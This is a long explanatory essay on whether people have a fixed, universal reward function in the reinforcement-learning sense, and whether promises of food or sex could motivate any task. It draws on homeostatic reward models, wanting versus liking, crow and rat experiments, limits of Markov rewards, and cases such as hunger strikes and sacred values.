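# Is the human reward function universal, and how far can people change their own?

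## What is a reward function, and do people have one?

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is in itself, apart from what it leads to. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over time. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the same theory to describe animals and people, which raises the question of what in a human being serves as the reward function.

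According to one view, people are like crows in that they will take on any challenge, however odd, if it leads to food or sex, so a fixed biological reward function is enough to explain everything they do. According to another, only humans reshape what they find rewarding, and they can move a long way from the biological basics. Part of the disagreement is about words, because researchers use "reward function" for two different things, and "universal" also has two meanings.

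### Rewards, values and a chocolate bar

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes two kinds of belief that people use to make decisions. The transition function contains beliefs about what leads to what, for example that if I am in the kitchen and open the fridge, I will find a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, such as 0 for the open fridge, which leaves me indifferent, and 10 for the chocolate. Coins on the kitchen table also have a reward of 0, but I can use them to get the same chocolate bar from a vending machine down the street with probability 0.5, because the machine often jams.

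The value of a state or an action, as distinct from its reward, is the total reward that the agent expects to follow from it. Opening the fridge has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking the coins to the machine has a value of 5, although neither the fridge nor the coins have any reward of their own. If a flatmate mentions having eaten the chocolate, the value of opening the fridge immediately drops to 0. If the person learns that someone has repaired the machine, the value of taking the coins to it rises to 10. The reward function stays the same in both cases, because the person has learned new facts without acquiring new tastes.

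In general the sum runs over the whole future, and later rewards count for less. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), the agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗR(t), where R(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a chocolate bar two steps away adds 8.1 to the sum instead of 10.

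The example also shows the difference between ends and means. For Rigoli, any outcome with a number other than zero is an end, something a person seeks or avoids for its own sake. An outcome with a zero is never an end, but it can be a means, as the coins are. Some things are both, as when a runner enjoys running and also runs for her health. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it blurs this distinction. A volunteer in a laboratory who has to read out words while ignoring the colour of the ink has the goal of reading them correctly, but she may not care about that for its own sake. She may only want to avoid boredom or please the experimenter.

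Values change with experience, and the standard account of how they do so is short enough to work through. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, uses a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Write V(s) for the value of the sound, V(s′) for the value of whatever comes after it, and r for the reward of the cheese, which is 1. The mouse's error is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

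and its new estimate of V(s) is the old one plus δ. Before any learning both values are 0, so δ = 1 and the value of the sound goes up to 1. The next time, the cheese comes as no surprise, δ is 0, and nothing changes. (Most versions multiply δ by a small learning rate, so that the value creeps up over many trials.) The theory owes much of its standing in neuroscience to a finding of Schultz, Dayan and Montague from 1997, that the activity of dopamine neurons seems to track this error.

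So the sound began with a value of 0 and now has a value of 1. Has it become a reward?

### Strict and broad senses

Whether people have a reward function depends on the definition. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) notes that the reward function has two roles in the textbook theory. It defines the best behaviour, which is whatever earns the most reward, and it describes the evaluative feedback that the agent gets. Butlin uses the second role to define a human reward function as a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning other values. The definition needs the word "innate" because learned values also feed into later learning. For example, a mouse that has come to value a sound can go on to value a light that precedes the sound. Without the restriction, the reward function would include everything the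 animal ever learned to value.

In this strict sense, to use Butlin's examples, a normal human reward function assigns positive numbers to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative numbers to injury and illness. It doesn't include ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, because people must learn to value them. A child who has never tasted ice cream, for example, has no attitude to it. Outside philosophy, the forum essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* also uses the strict sense, treating "innate drives" and "primary rewards" as other names for the brain's reward function.

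Rigoli uses the term broadly, to mean whatever a person currently treats as an end when making a decision. The reward function then includes both innate incentives, which evolution has made attractive or aversive without learning, and acquired incentives, which were neutral at first but which the person now seeks or avoids for their own sake. He considers the objection that a learned value cannot, by definition, belong to the reward function. He replies that if we want to find out whether an agent can learn its ends, we can't start by defining ends as things it didn't learn. The question is worth asking because rats will work for a cue that once came with food even after the food itself has become repellent to them.

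A woman takes up chess at thirty because colleagues she likes play at lunch. She enjoys the company and the occasional compliment. Ten years later she has moved to another city, plays through old games alone at midnight, and would be sorry to lose this even if nobody ever knew about it. Her reward function has not changed in the strict sense. Company, approval, and perhaps the satisfaction of getting better at something rewarded her from the start, and chess became more valuable to her because it kept leading to them. In the broad sense her reward function has changed, because it used to assign chess a value of zero and now assigns it a positive one.

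Both descriptions fit the same facts. In the strict sense, the claim that people never change their reward function is hard to refute, because no amount of devotion to chess, mathematics or God would count against it unless somebody showed that an inborn evaluation had itself shifted. In the broad sense, the claim is easier to refute and probably false.

De Font-Reaulx calls the two positions "nativism" and the "goal-based view", and thinks neither can stand as it is. If nativism is right and reward is only the inborn signal, then science and love are merely ways to trigger that signal, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it directly. Yet people treat such behaviour as pathological (his example is compulsive doomscrolling) and can resist it on reflection. On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of acquired goals. People presumably acquire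 these goals by learning, but learning needs a target to improve towards, and the goal was supposed to be that target. The ambition to prove the Goldbach conjecture also differs in kind from a taste for calories.

His own proposal separates the two jobs that Butlin also distinguished. The mind learns from the inborn signals, but it uses them to estimate a further quantity, "basic value", which it tries to get more of. He compares this with sight, where a signal on the retina carries information about distance but is not itself the distance. Someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less has corrected an estimate by inference, with no new reward signal. On this account the target never changes, and the chess player has only raised her estimate of chess's basic value. This avoids the regress. But basic value is defined only by its role in regulating motivation,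 so it is hard to see what a person could come to pursue that would count as evidence against the account.

### The reward paradox

All of these proposals need a source of numerical reward. A program that plays Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score through a channel separate from the picture on the screen. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals have no such channel. When an animal eats a berry, the taste is a sensory observation like any other, and the animal has to work out for itself how good it is. They call this the "reward paradox".

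The usual explanation is that natural selection has equipped animals with fixed mechanisms that turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, where the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, signals the body's needs to the dopamine system. They find it less convincing for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger is worth less to a student who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. A defender of fixed mechanisms could reply that the vegetarian may enjoy the taste of meat as much as ever, but that other considerations outweigh it. We therefore can't tell from this example alone whether the reward has changed or only the hamburger's value.

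For bodily needs there is an exact proposal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the way that organisms keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Each variable has a set point, its ideal level. The "drive" is the distance between the present state and the set point, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it shortens that distance. For a single variable and the plainest measure of distance:

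reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|

Suppose an animal's set point for water is 10. If its level is 6, drinking two units raises it to 8, so its distance from the set point falls from 4 to 2 and the reward is 2. If its level is 9, the same drink raises it to 11, so the distance stays at 1 and the reward is 0. If its level is already 10, the drink moves it two units away from the set point and the reward is −2. An intake that rewards a deprived animal therefore becomes a punishment once the animal has had enough. This matters in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a 2023 paper on salt appetite that uses the one-variable version of the theory.

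The general formula combines many variables by raising each deviation to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root of the sum. Keramati and Gutkin require n to be larger than m, and m larger than 1, to match how animals behave. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deviation. Two units of water are then worth 16 − 4 = 12 at level 6, but only 4 − 0 = 4 at level 8, whereas plain distance gives 2 in both cases. The formula can therefore capture the fact that food is better the hungrier you are.

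They also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective in this theory, provided the animal discounts future rewards. The behaviour that collects the most discounted reward is then exactly the behaviour that keeps discounted deviations smallest. Without discounting, this fails. Each reward is a difference between two distances, so the rewards along any path add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, and the distances in between cancel out. An animal that did not discount the future would therefore have no reason to avoid coming close to death on the way, so long as it recovered afterwards. When later rewards count for less, the distances in between no longer cancel, so they affect the total.

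The reward value of water changes throughout the day with a person's thirst, but the rule that determines this value stays fixed. Thirst is an input to the reward function, so getting thirsty doesn't change the function itself.

Rigoli describes an experiment by Balleine (1992) in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed one group until it was full and let both groups press the lever with the food supply switched off. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, and they could taste it on a full stomach, they stopped after a few trials. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that food is worth little to them when they are full, so the value an animal uses in planning can lag behind the state of its body.

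### Set points for money and moral worth

Juechems and Summerfield extend the formula to the rest of human life. They suggest that people learn new set points for things like financial stability, moral worth or health, and that progress towards any of them is rewarding in the same way as water is to a thirsty animal. A schoolgirl who decides to become a lawyer does what brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for her exams and seeing less of her friends, rather than searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

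Juechems and Summerfield argue that people can have set points even for money, although getting rich seldom seems to cure people of wanting more. They cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to work until they had made a fixed sum and then go home, even on busy days when another hour would have paid unusually well. They also cite an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so that two lions and six elephants paid two units. People's choices depended on both the size of each offer and the current shortage, and activity in a region in the middle of the frontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary because both animals ultimately turned into cash.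 A further limitation is that the payment rule made balance profitable, so the experiment shows that people can track a balance when it pays to, but gives little evidence about whether they adopt such set points unprompted.

They admit to a larger gap. Evolution can supply the set point for water, but it is unclear what supplies the one for climbing a mountain. If reward is just progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose goals for their reward. Perhaps simple needs give rise to simple goals, which then require more complex ones. Friends and advertisers suggest many goals too. But they write that "we do not know how goals are computed", and they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. If every goal is ultimately a means of meeting needs such as food and safety, then the new set points only serve a fixed reward function, but if some goals are arbitrary, they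 are new ends, and people do reshape what they find rewarding.

### Wanting and liking

Not all behaviour aims at a set point. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't relieve hunger, and animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Such results helped make theories based on drives less popular, and Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that theories based on incentives have largely replaced them. Juechems and Summerfield concede that "liking" alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach.

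Liking is the pleasure of getting something, and wanting is the pull towards it. They usually occur together, but Berridge has long argued that they are separate brain processes and that one can occur without the other. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the urge that dopamine-related systems produce rather than a considered desire. He cites cocaine users who, under some conditions, work for infusions of the drug at doses too low for them to feel anything. In another experiment, thirsty volunteers saw smiling or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after the smiling faces and did the opposite after the angry ones, but their reported mood did not change. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) adds that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but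 altering dopamine does not reliably change their pleasure reactions.

Rolls (2025) disputes the split in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calling it an "apparent" dissociation. In his theory, genes specify certain goals, and the same specification explains both why an animal works to reach a goal and what emotion it feels on reaching it. He considers this an efficient arrangement for evolution. Still, the dopamine experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting is simply expected pleasure.

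Rigoli takes the reward function to be about wanting rather than enjoying, because it is meant to explain decisions. Someone in an advanced stage of addiction may want the drug intensely but hardly enjoy it. Anyone who asks whether people can change what they find rewarding should therefore say whether they mean what people want or what they enjoy.

### Reasons to doubt that there is one

Butlin defines the human reward function but is not sure it exists. He writes that we have reward functions "if we engage in reinforcement learning", and he gives several reasons why we might not.

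One question is who the agent is. In the standard theory, reward enters the agent from outside, but in an organism the reward signal arises inside the head. If we keep the theory's boundary between the agent and what lies outside it, the agent that receives the reward is something within the brain, smaller than the person. Butlin cites the computer scientist Andrew Barto for the conclusion that such agents are homunculi, little men inside our minds. An electrode that triggers the reward signal could be good by the homunculus's standard. Butlin adds that nobody has settled how pleasure relates to reward. It might be the reward itself, the signal of it, or one rewarding thing among others.

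People also seem to have more than one system for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, then the person has no single reward function. Two systems could learn from the same signals, but Rigoli's account suggests that their reward functions differ. In that account, a simple learning process takes innate incentives as its input and stores a value with whatever cue came before them. The planning process then treats that stored value as a reward. Such a person would have a reward function in the strict sense for learning and another in the broad sense for planning. We would not need to choose between the two definitions, because each would describe a different part of the same mind.

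Butlin's most radical doubt is that reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of human choice altogether, in which case people have no reward function. He cites Juechems and Summerfield, but their own theory is less radical. It still gives each outcome a number, equal to the person's distance from their set points before the outcome minus the distance after. In this theory, the score doesn't come from outside the person, so there is no guarantee that the set points stay fixed. It seems safe to say that people have inborn evaluations from which they learn other values. Whether these evaluations form a single rule that gives each outcome one number is an open question.

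### Universal across people, universal across tasks

A reward function is universal across people if all human beings share it, and universal across tasks if it can motivate any task. It can have either property without the other. Everyone gets thirsty, but the promise of a glass of water would not motivate many people to finish a law degree. One man's private obsession might motivate him to do any task but not interest anyone else. The argument about crows, food and sex depends on universality across tasks, so a survey showing that people in every culture enjoy sweet things would not support it.

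What counts as modifying a reward function depends on the sense of the term. In the strict sense, an inborn evaluation has to change, so that, for example, sweetness stops being attractive or injury stops being bad. Taking up a hobby doesn't qualify, and neither does losing one's appetite after lunch. Repeated use of an addictive drug might, since it alters the brain in ways that change how much the user values the drug, although Rigoli doubts that experience often erases the value of an innate incentive. In the broad sense, it is enough that something which used to matter only for what it led to, or not at all, now matters by itself, or that an old end has stopped mattering. By that standard, the rats that work for a cue after the food has turned repellent have also modified their reward functions, which weakens the claim that only humans can do so. People might still be distinctive in doing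 it on purpose. The chess player's reward function changed in the broad sense, but she only wanted company at lunch and didn't set out to change it.

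## Can any task be made worth doing by promising food or sex?

Hardly anyone cares how many orange things there are in the world, but a hungry man will paint a fence orange for his dinner. The food-or-sex argument extends this to everything that people might do:

1. The agent has a fixed reward function that gives positive numbers to food and sex.
2. It is possible to make food or sex depend on any task.
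3. The agent can find out that they depend on it.
4. Therefore the agent can come to want to do any task, without any change in its reward function.

When someone is promised food or sex for painting a fence, the painting still has a reward of zero, but it gains value because of what it leads to, like coins that could buy a chocolate bar. Crows solve strange puzzles for a scrap of meat. On this view, someone who trains as a lawyer is doing much the same thing over a longer period.

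The conclusion is only about what could motivate people. Anyone who thinks that food and sex explain everything people do must also show that these incentives actually motivate them.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a forum essay about AI modelled on the brain, accepts the argument's first premise and adds that learning shapes people's motives to fit their built-in reward function. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an informal reply to people who think a mind can revise any of its goals by criticising them, argues that a new goal can motivate someone only by drawing on a goal they already have. If somebody urges a medical student to devote his life to painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, the reasoning is valid, but the student doesn't care. However, the same essay lists eighteen inborn human urges, including curiosity,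 a sense of fairness and the wish to be liked as well as hunger and the sex drive. So one can accept that new goals must draw on old ones without accepting that the old ones must be food or sex.

The best-known similar argument is in "Reward is enough" (2021), where the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. They imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn that reward, the robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, remember where things go, and persuade small children to make less mess. Silver and his colleagues start from one simple reward and ask which abilities an agent would need to pursue it, whereas the food-or-sex argument starts from an arbitrary task and attaches a reward to it. They think a single number can guide everything an agent does,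 which several of their critics dispute, but they don't claim that people work only for food and sex.

### What crows do for food

Scientific American's *Crows Understand Analogies* describes crows that carve thin strips of wood into skewers and bend wire into hooks to get food. The most famous crow to bend wire was Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow in Oxford. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported in 2002 that she bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube in nine of ten valid trials.

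Crows can also work through several steps when only the last one yields food. *Hierarchical principles of embodied reinforcement learning* (2020) illustrates a problem in which a New Caledonian crow picks up a stick, uses it to pull a stone out of a tube, and then uses the stone to work a mechanism that releases food. According to *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022), the crow had solved related problems before, and it solved this one after a brief inspection, without further training.

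Logan (2023), in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, describes another standard task, in which food floats out of reach in a clear tube partly full of water and a crow can raise it by dropping in stones. Jelbert and colleagues found in 2014 that New Caledonian crows preferred objects that sink to objects that float, and a tube of water to a tube of sand. The birds failed a version in which stones dropped into one tube raised the water in another through a hidden connection.

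A food reward can also depend on something arbitrary. Big Think describes an experiment in which two crows chose between shapes, each with a fixed probability of food, such as 20% for a cross and 50% for a square. Random pecking would have picked the better shape half the time, but both crows picked it 76% of the time over about 5,000 trials. They did as well a month later without further training.

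In *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* (Miller, Gruber and colleagues, 2020), six wild-caught crows chose between two tools, or between a tool and some food. One device released its food when a stone fell on a platform, and the other required a stick. The crows left the tool alone when they could do better without it. But unlike the adult humans, they didn't reliably avoid tools that were useless for the device in front of them, and they struggled when they had to consider two devices, two tools and two qualities of food at once. The crows worked for meat or apple, although the experimenters did not generally keep them hungry. The 88 children who did the same tasks worked for stickers, and the 20 adults worked for money.

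Food can get crows to do difficult and unfamiliar things, but "any challenge" is an exaggeration. Most of these tasks consist of poking, pulling and dropping things close to food, which is roughly how New Caledonian crows forage anyway. The experiment with shapes is a better test because the shapes have nothing to do with food in nature, but the birds only had to peck. Individual crows also differ, and part of Pendergraft's dissertation examines the individual and social factors that affect whether American crows learn to pull up food on a string. There is some evidence that using a tool puts New Caledonian crows in a better mood, so food may not be their only reward.

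According to the University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025), the psychologist B. F. Skinner first tried to train crows to guide missiles but found them intractable. He then switched to pigeons, which readily pecked at targets on aerial photographs for food. This is only an anecdote, and Skinner may have handled the crows badly, but he was offering the right reward and knew more than almost anyone about how to use it.

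### How much work a meal can buy

Food and water become less rewarding as the need for them shrinks, so even a willing crow stops working for food when it is full. The forum essay *Viewing animals as economic agents* points out that repeating a task can also raise the reward needed to do it again. You might do a push-up for a dollar, but after a hundred push-ups you might refuse to do another for a hundred dollars.

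This limits what a promise of food can achieve. Suppose no amount of food is worth more to someone this evening than a large dinner. If the effort or pain of a task outweighs that dinner, she won't do it for any amount of food. Other goods can't always make up the difference, because no amount of water compensates an animal for having nothing to eat.

A trainer can make food worth more by keeping the animal hungry. *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) models the perceived reward of salt as μ × r, where r is the amount of reward and μ is the animal's current motivation. Normally μ is −1, so very salty food repels the animal. After a salt-free diet, μ can become positive, and the same food attracts it. The trainer therefore needs some control over the animal's bodily state. Hunger can raise the value of food only so far before the animal is too weak to work.

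One way around satiety is to promise many meals spread over the future, but then delay becomes a problem. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur fitted a simple formula to the choices of pigeons:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of food, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. V is the amount of immediate food the animal would find equally attractive. With k = 0.5 and D in seconds, ten pellets after 20 seconds are worth 10/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.91 of a pellet now. After an hour, they are worth 10/1801 ≈ 0.006 of a pellet. You would have to promise 1,801 pellets in an hour to match the value of one pellet now. At the usual 45 milligrams each, that is about four days' food for a rat.

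The formula also predicts that an animal's preference can change as the rewards get closer. Two pellets after 2 seconds are worth 1, so the animal prefers them to ten pellets after 20 seconds. If both delays are 20 seconds longer, the two pellets are worth about 0.17 and the ten about 0.48, so the animal prefers the ten. It switches back when the small reward gets close. An animal that has started a long task for a big meal may therefore abandon it for a snack. The constant discount factor γ of the standard theory can't produce this switch, because an equal extra wait shrinks both rewards by the same proportion.

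These numbers depend heavily on k, and corvids can be patient. Gizmodo describes a version of the marshmallow test in which seven crows and five ravens could trade food for something better, or for more of the same, if they waited. They were much more willing to wait for better food (the usual favourite was fried pork fat) than for more of the same. Miller and colleagues also cite ravens that passed up an immediate reward to choose a tool for opening a box that had been out of sight for up to 17 hours, although other researchers have questioned how to interpret this.

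People wait far longer than this for rewards. A law student, for example, waits years. But she gets marks, praise and perhaps money along the way, so it is hard to say that the promise of food years later is what keeps her studying.

### When food gets in the way

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. In "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961) they describe a raccoon that learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again, as raccoons do with food such as crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and at first did so eagerly. Over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes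 to move four coins about six feet, and it didn't get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". It undermines the claim that food or sex can make any task worth doing more than an ordinary failure to learn would, because these animals had already learned the task and were still hungry. Apparently they came to treat the coin as food because it was connected with food, and this kept them from putting it in the bank. A reward like this can't be attached to just any behaviour, because it also triggers instinctive behaviour that can interfere with the task.

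The classic successes of animal training may be partly due to luck. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, a reply to Silver and his colleagues, Roitblat notes that rats in a bare box tend to touch a lever anyway and that pigeons will peck a lit key in the dark even without a reward. Experimenters discovered only years later that the lever and the key had been "fortunate choices". He also argues that reward can only select among actions that the animal already produces, so a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much reward it would get from living like a bat.

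A defender can answer that the argument is about motivation, and that the mouse might be fully motivated to fly even though it can't. That's fair, but it narrows "any task" to any task the agent is able to do, and the pigs still count against that narrower claim because they were able to do theirs.

Another difficulty is learning how much reward a task brings. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that an agent learning from experience would have to found companies over and over to estimate the reward of doing so, and that a lifetime is too short for this. People have a large advantage over crows here, because somebody can tell them what they will get. They still have to believe the promise, so it won't work if it comes from a known liar.

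### Tasks that a reward rule cannot express

Even if an agent is able, hungry and trusting, some tasks can't be captured by rewards that depend only on the present situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) studied these rules, called Markov reward functions, for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, and a ranking of particular sequences of events. For each kind, it proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

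For example, suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and its task is to press the same colour in both, whether red or blue. "Red, red" earns more than "red, blue" only if pressing red in the second room has a higher reward than pressing blue there. But "blue, blue" earns more than "blue, red" only if pressing blue there has the higher reward, so no pair of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

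The problem disappears if the rule can take the past into account. Somebody who watches the agent in both rooms can hand over dinner only when the colours match. The theorem doesn't refute the food-or-sex argument, because that argument allows a person with a memory to decide when to give the reward. It does count against the stronger idea that an inborn rule responding only to the current stimulus, such as sweetness on the tongue, could specify every task by itself. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to three broad classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which the agent cares about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An instruction to always leave yourself a way back is an example of a modal task.

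In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes gives a different kind of example, in which you are designing the brain of a young songbird that can already judge how good its song is. To improve the song, you would give more reward for better singing. But the bird must also decide how much time to spend practising, and a bad singer needs more practice, so for that decision you would give more reward when the song is bad. A single signal can't do both jobs. The bird can manage if different parts of its brain learn from different signals, but then it no longer has one reward function in any simple sense.

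*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) most directly disputes the idea that reward is a single number. It argues that hunger, thirst, sexual contact and the avoidance of pain are separate objectives in an animal, served by separate biological systems. An animal must respond to pain immediately, but it can leave hunger for hours or days. The paper adds that giving each objective a weight and adding them up rules out some good compromises. For example, suppose an animal can choose 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. A weighted sum therefore never selects the compromise, even though the animal needs both food and water.

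This is evidence against weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out a single number. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, large shortages count for disproportionately more than small ones. If the set points for food and water are both 10, with n = 4 and m = 2 as before, either extreme leaves a drive of 100 and the compromise leaves a drive of about 51. The animal therefore picks the compromise, even though each outcome gets a single number. It is harder to explain with a single number why someone won't give up one thing for any amount of another.

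### Hunger and principle

The strongest human evidence for how powerfully food can motivate people comes from the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45. The physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues put 36 conscientious objectors on a diet of very roughly half their usual calories for six months, and the men lost about a quarter of their weight. They talked and dreamed about food, collected recipes and read cookbooks. Their other interests faded, including their interest in sex, which counts against the theory that food and sex are interchangeable ways to motivate anybody.

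But the experiment also provides evidence that hunger doesn't always decide what people do. The men had volunteered because they wanted to help doctors treat starving civilians after the war. Some broke the diet, but most kept to it for months, in a city full of food, while thinking about little else.

Hunger strikers go further. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death to demand the status of political prisoners, although the prison went on bringing them meals. This is a counterexample to the literal claim that food can motivate any task. If the task is to refuse all food until you die, a promise of food can't make it worth doing, because doing it means never getting the food. For the same reason, sex can't be the payment for lifelong celibacy. (Someone who expects to collect the payment after death might disagree.)

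Defenders of a fixed reward function can reasonably reply that loyalty to comrades and the wish for their respect may themselves be inborn incentives, strong enough in these men to outweigh hunger. If so, the fixed function includes much more than food and sex. The strikers' example refutes the argument that any task can be made worth doing by promising food or sex, but it doesn't show that anyone changed an inborn evaluation.

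Some people also refuse to trade what they hold sacred. In a 2007 study, Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something important, such as land or the right of return. Among people who regarded the matter as sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. This was a survey, so some respondents might have behaved differently if offered real money. Still, if incentives simply added up, the material benefit should have made the deal at least slightly more acceptable.

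Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some preferences of this kind. They have in mind a lexicographic ordering, in which a person compares two options by honour, say, and considers food only if the honour is equal. A single number can still work if honour and food both come in whole units and the amount of food is limited. If food never exceeds 999 units, for example, the score 1000 × honour + food gives exactly the right order. Without an upper limit, enough food would eventually outweigh a unit of honour, and the formula would give the wrong order. (When both honour and food vary continuously, no formula works at all.) Since nobody can eat an unlimited dinner, a fixed reward function could describe a person who won't give up her honour for food by assigning honour a value that no dinner can match. Food then couldn't motivate her to do anything dishonourable.

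### Sex

Many people go to great trouble for sex, but there is less experimental evidence than one might expect that it drives behaviour far removed from it. Studies of "mating primes" seemed for a while to provide some. In a typical study, men who had looked at photographs of attractive women or read a romantic story said they were more willing to buy conspicuous luxuries and take risks than men who had seen something neutral. Psychologists' explanation was that the prime had activated a motive to attract a mate, which made the men want to show off. If that were right, sexual motives could influence decisions about watches and cars without the buyer noticing.

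Shanks and colleagues (2015) statistically combined the published results in this literature and found strong signs that researchers had left negative findings unpublished or had tried different analyses until one came out positive. They then ran eight studies of their own, with more than 1,600 participants in total, and none reproduced the effects. The original findings therefore seem to deserve very little weight.

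The failure doesn't show that sex is a weak incentive. Looking at a photograph is very different from having a real chance of sex, and a man may well buy a car to impress a particular person. But even if the original studies had held up, they would have given the food-or-sex argument only limited support, because a small shift in people's stated preferences after seeing a photograph doesn't mean they would take on any task.

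Evolution doesn't show that every desire is really for food or sex either. Vamplew and colleagues note that natural selection favours whatever leads to reproduction, but that an organism need not represent reproduction as a goal. It may want orgasm, or the company of its young, and reproduce as a result. Even if music evolved because it attracted mates, a woman practising the cello alone may simply want to play.

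### From "could" to "does"

A promise of food could get a person to do many tasks if they were hungry enough, believed the promise, and were able to do the task without too much unpleasantness or risk. That doesn't mean people do those tasks for food now. Someone might read a novel in exchange for a meal, but we couldn't infer from this why they read their last one. Paying people can reduce their interest in things they used to do for fun, which would be odd if they had been doing them for payment all along.

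It is usually possible to imagine a hidden reward behind a behaviour, which makes it easy to move from saying that reward could produce the behaviour to saying that it does. According to the TechTalks article, the linguist Noam Chomsky made this objection to Skinner's account of language. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that some feature of the painting had previously led to a reward for saying "Dutch". But the viewer could just as well have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner would have supposed a different reward each time, so his account could explain the remark afterwards but couldn't have predicted it. Roitblat thinks "Reward is enough" has the same defect, because it defines intelligence by success in maximising reward and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward.

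He also recalls the explanation that the Aztecs practiced human sacrifice because they were short of meat. This explanation is testable, and the evidence suggests that food wasn't the motive, though it could have been. Other protein was available. Only certain privileged people, who already had enough to eat, ate the victims, and they ate only some parts. This would have been a very inefficient way to feed the hungry.

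Glukhov applies similar reasoning to money. The typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they would from legal work. Glukhov concludes that expected reward doesn't explain either choice. This conclusion is hasty, because people may overestimate their chances, and criminals may discount the future steeply. One can also count a sense of "calling" as part of the innovator's reward. But Glukhov is right that if we can add whatever reward is needed to explain what someone did, reward can explain any choice and so can't predict which one people will make. A calling is also a different reward from food or sex.

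The claim is easier to test in animals, because an experimenter controls the food. Balleine's full rats stopped pressing a lever soon after they tasted the food it delivered while full, which is good evidence that they had been pressing for the food. Mathematicians, however, often do some of their best work after lunch, which suggests that they aren't working for food.

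## Do people and other animals work for anything besides food and sex?

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues put a mechanical puzzle in the cages of four rhesus monkeys. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover. There was nothing under the cover, and nobody rewarded the monkeys for lifting it. They worked on the puzzle anyway, and after twelve days they were much better at it than four monkeys who had lived with the same parts unassembled. In a related study, two monkeys worked on a harder puzzle for about ten hours while the experimenter kept putting it back together.

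When Harlow's group then hid food in the puzzle, the monkeys made more mistakes and solved it less often. The food should have helped if monkeys work only for food. Perhaps a monkey that knows there is a raisin inside goes straight for the cover and forgets the pin. That would resemble what happened with the Brelands' pigs, which could carry coins to a bank until they began to treat the coins as food.

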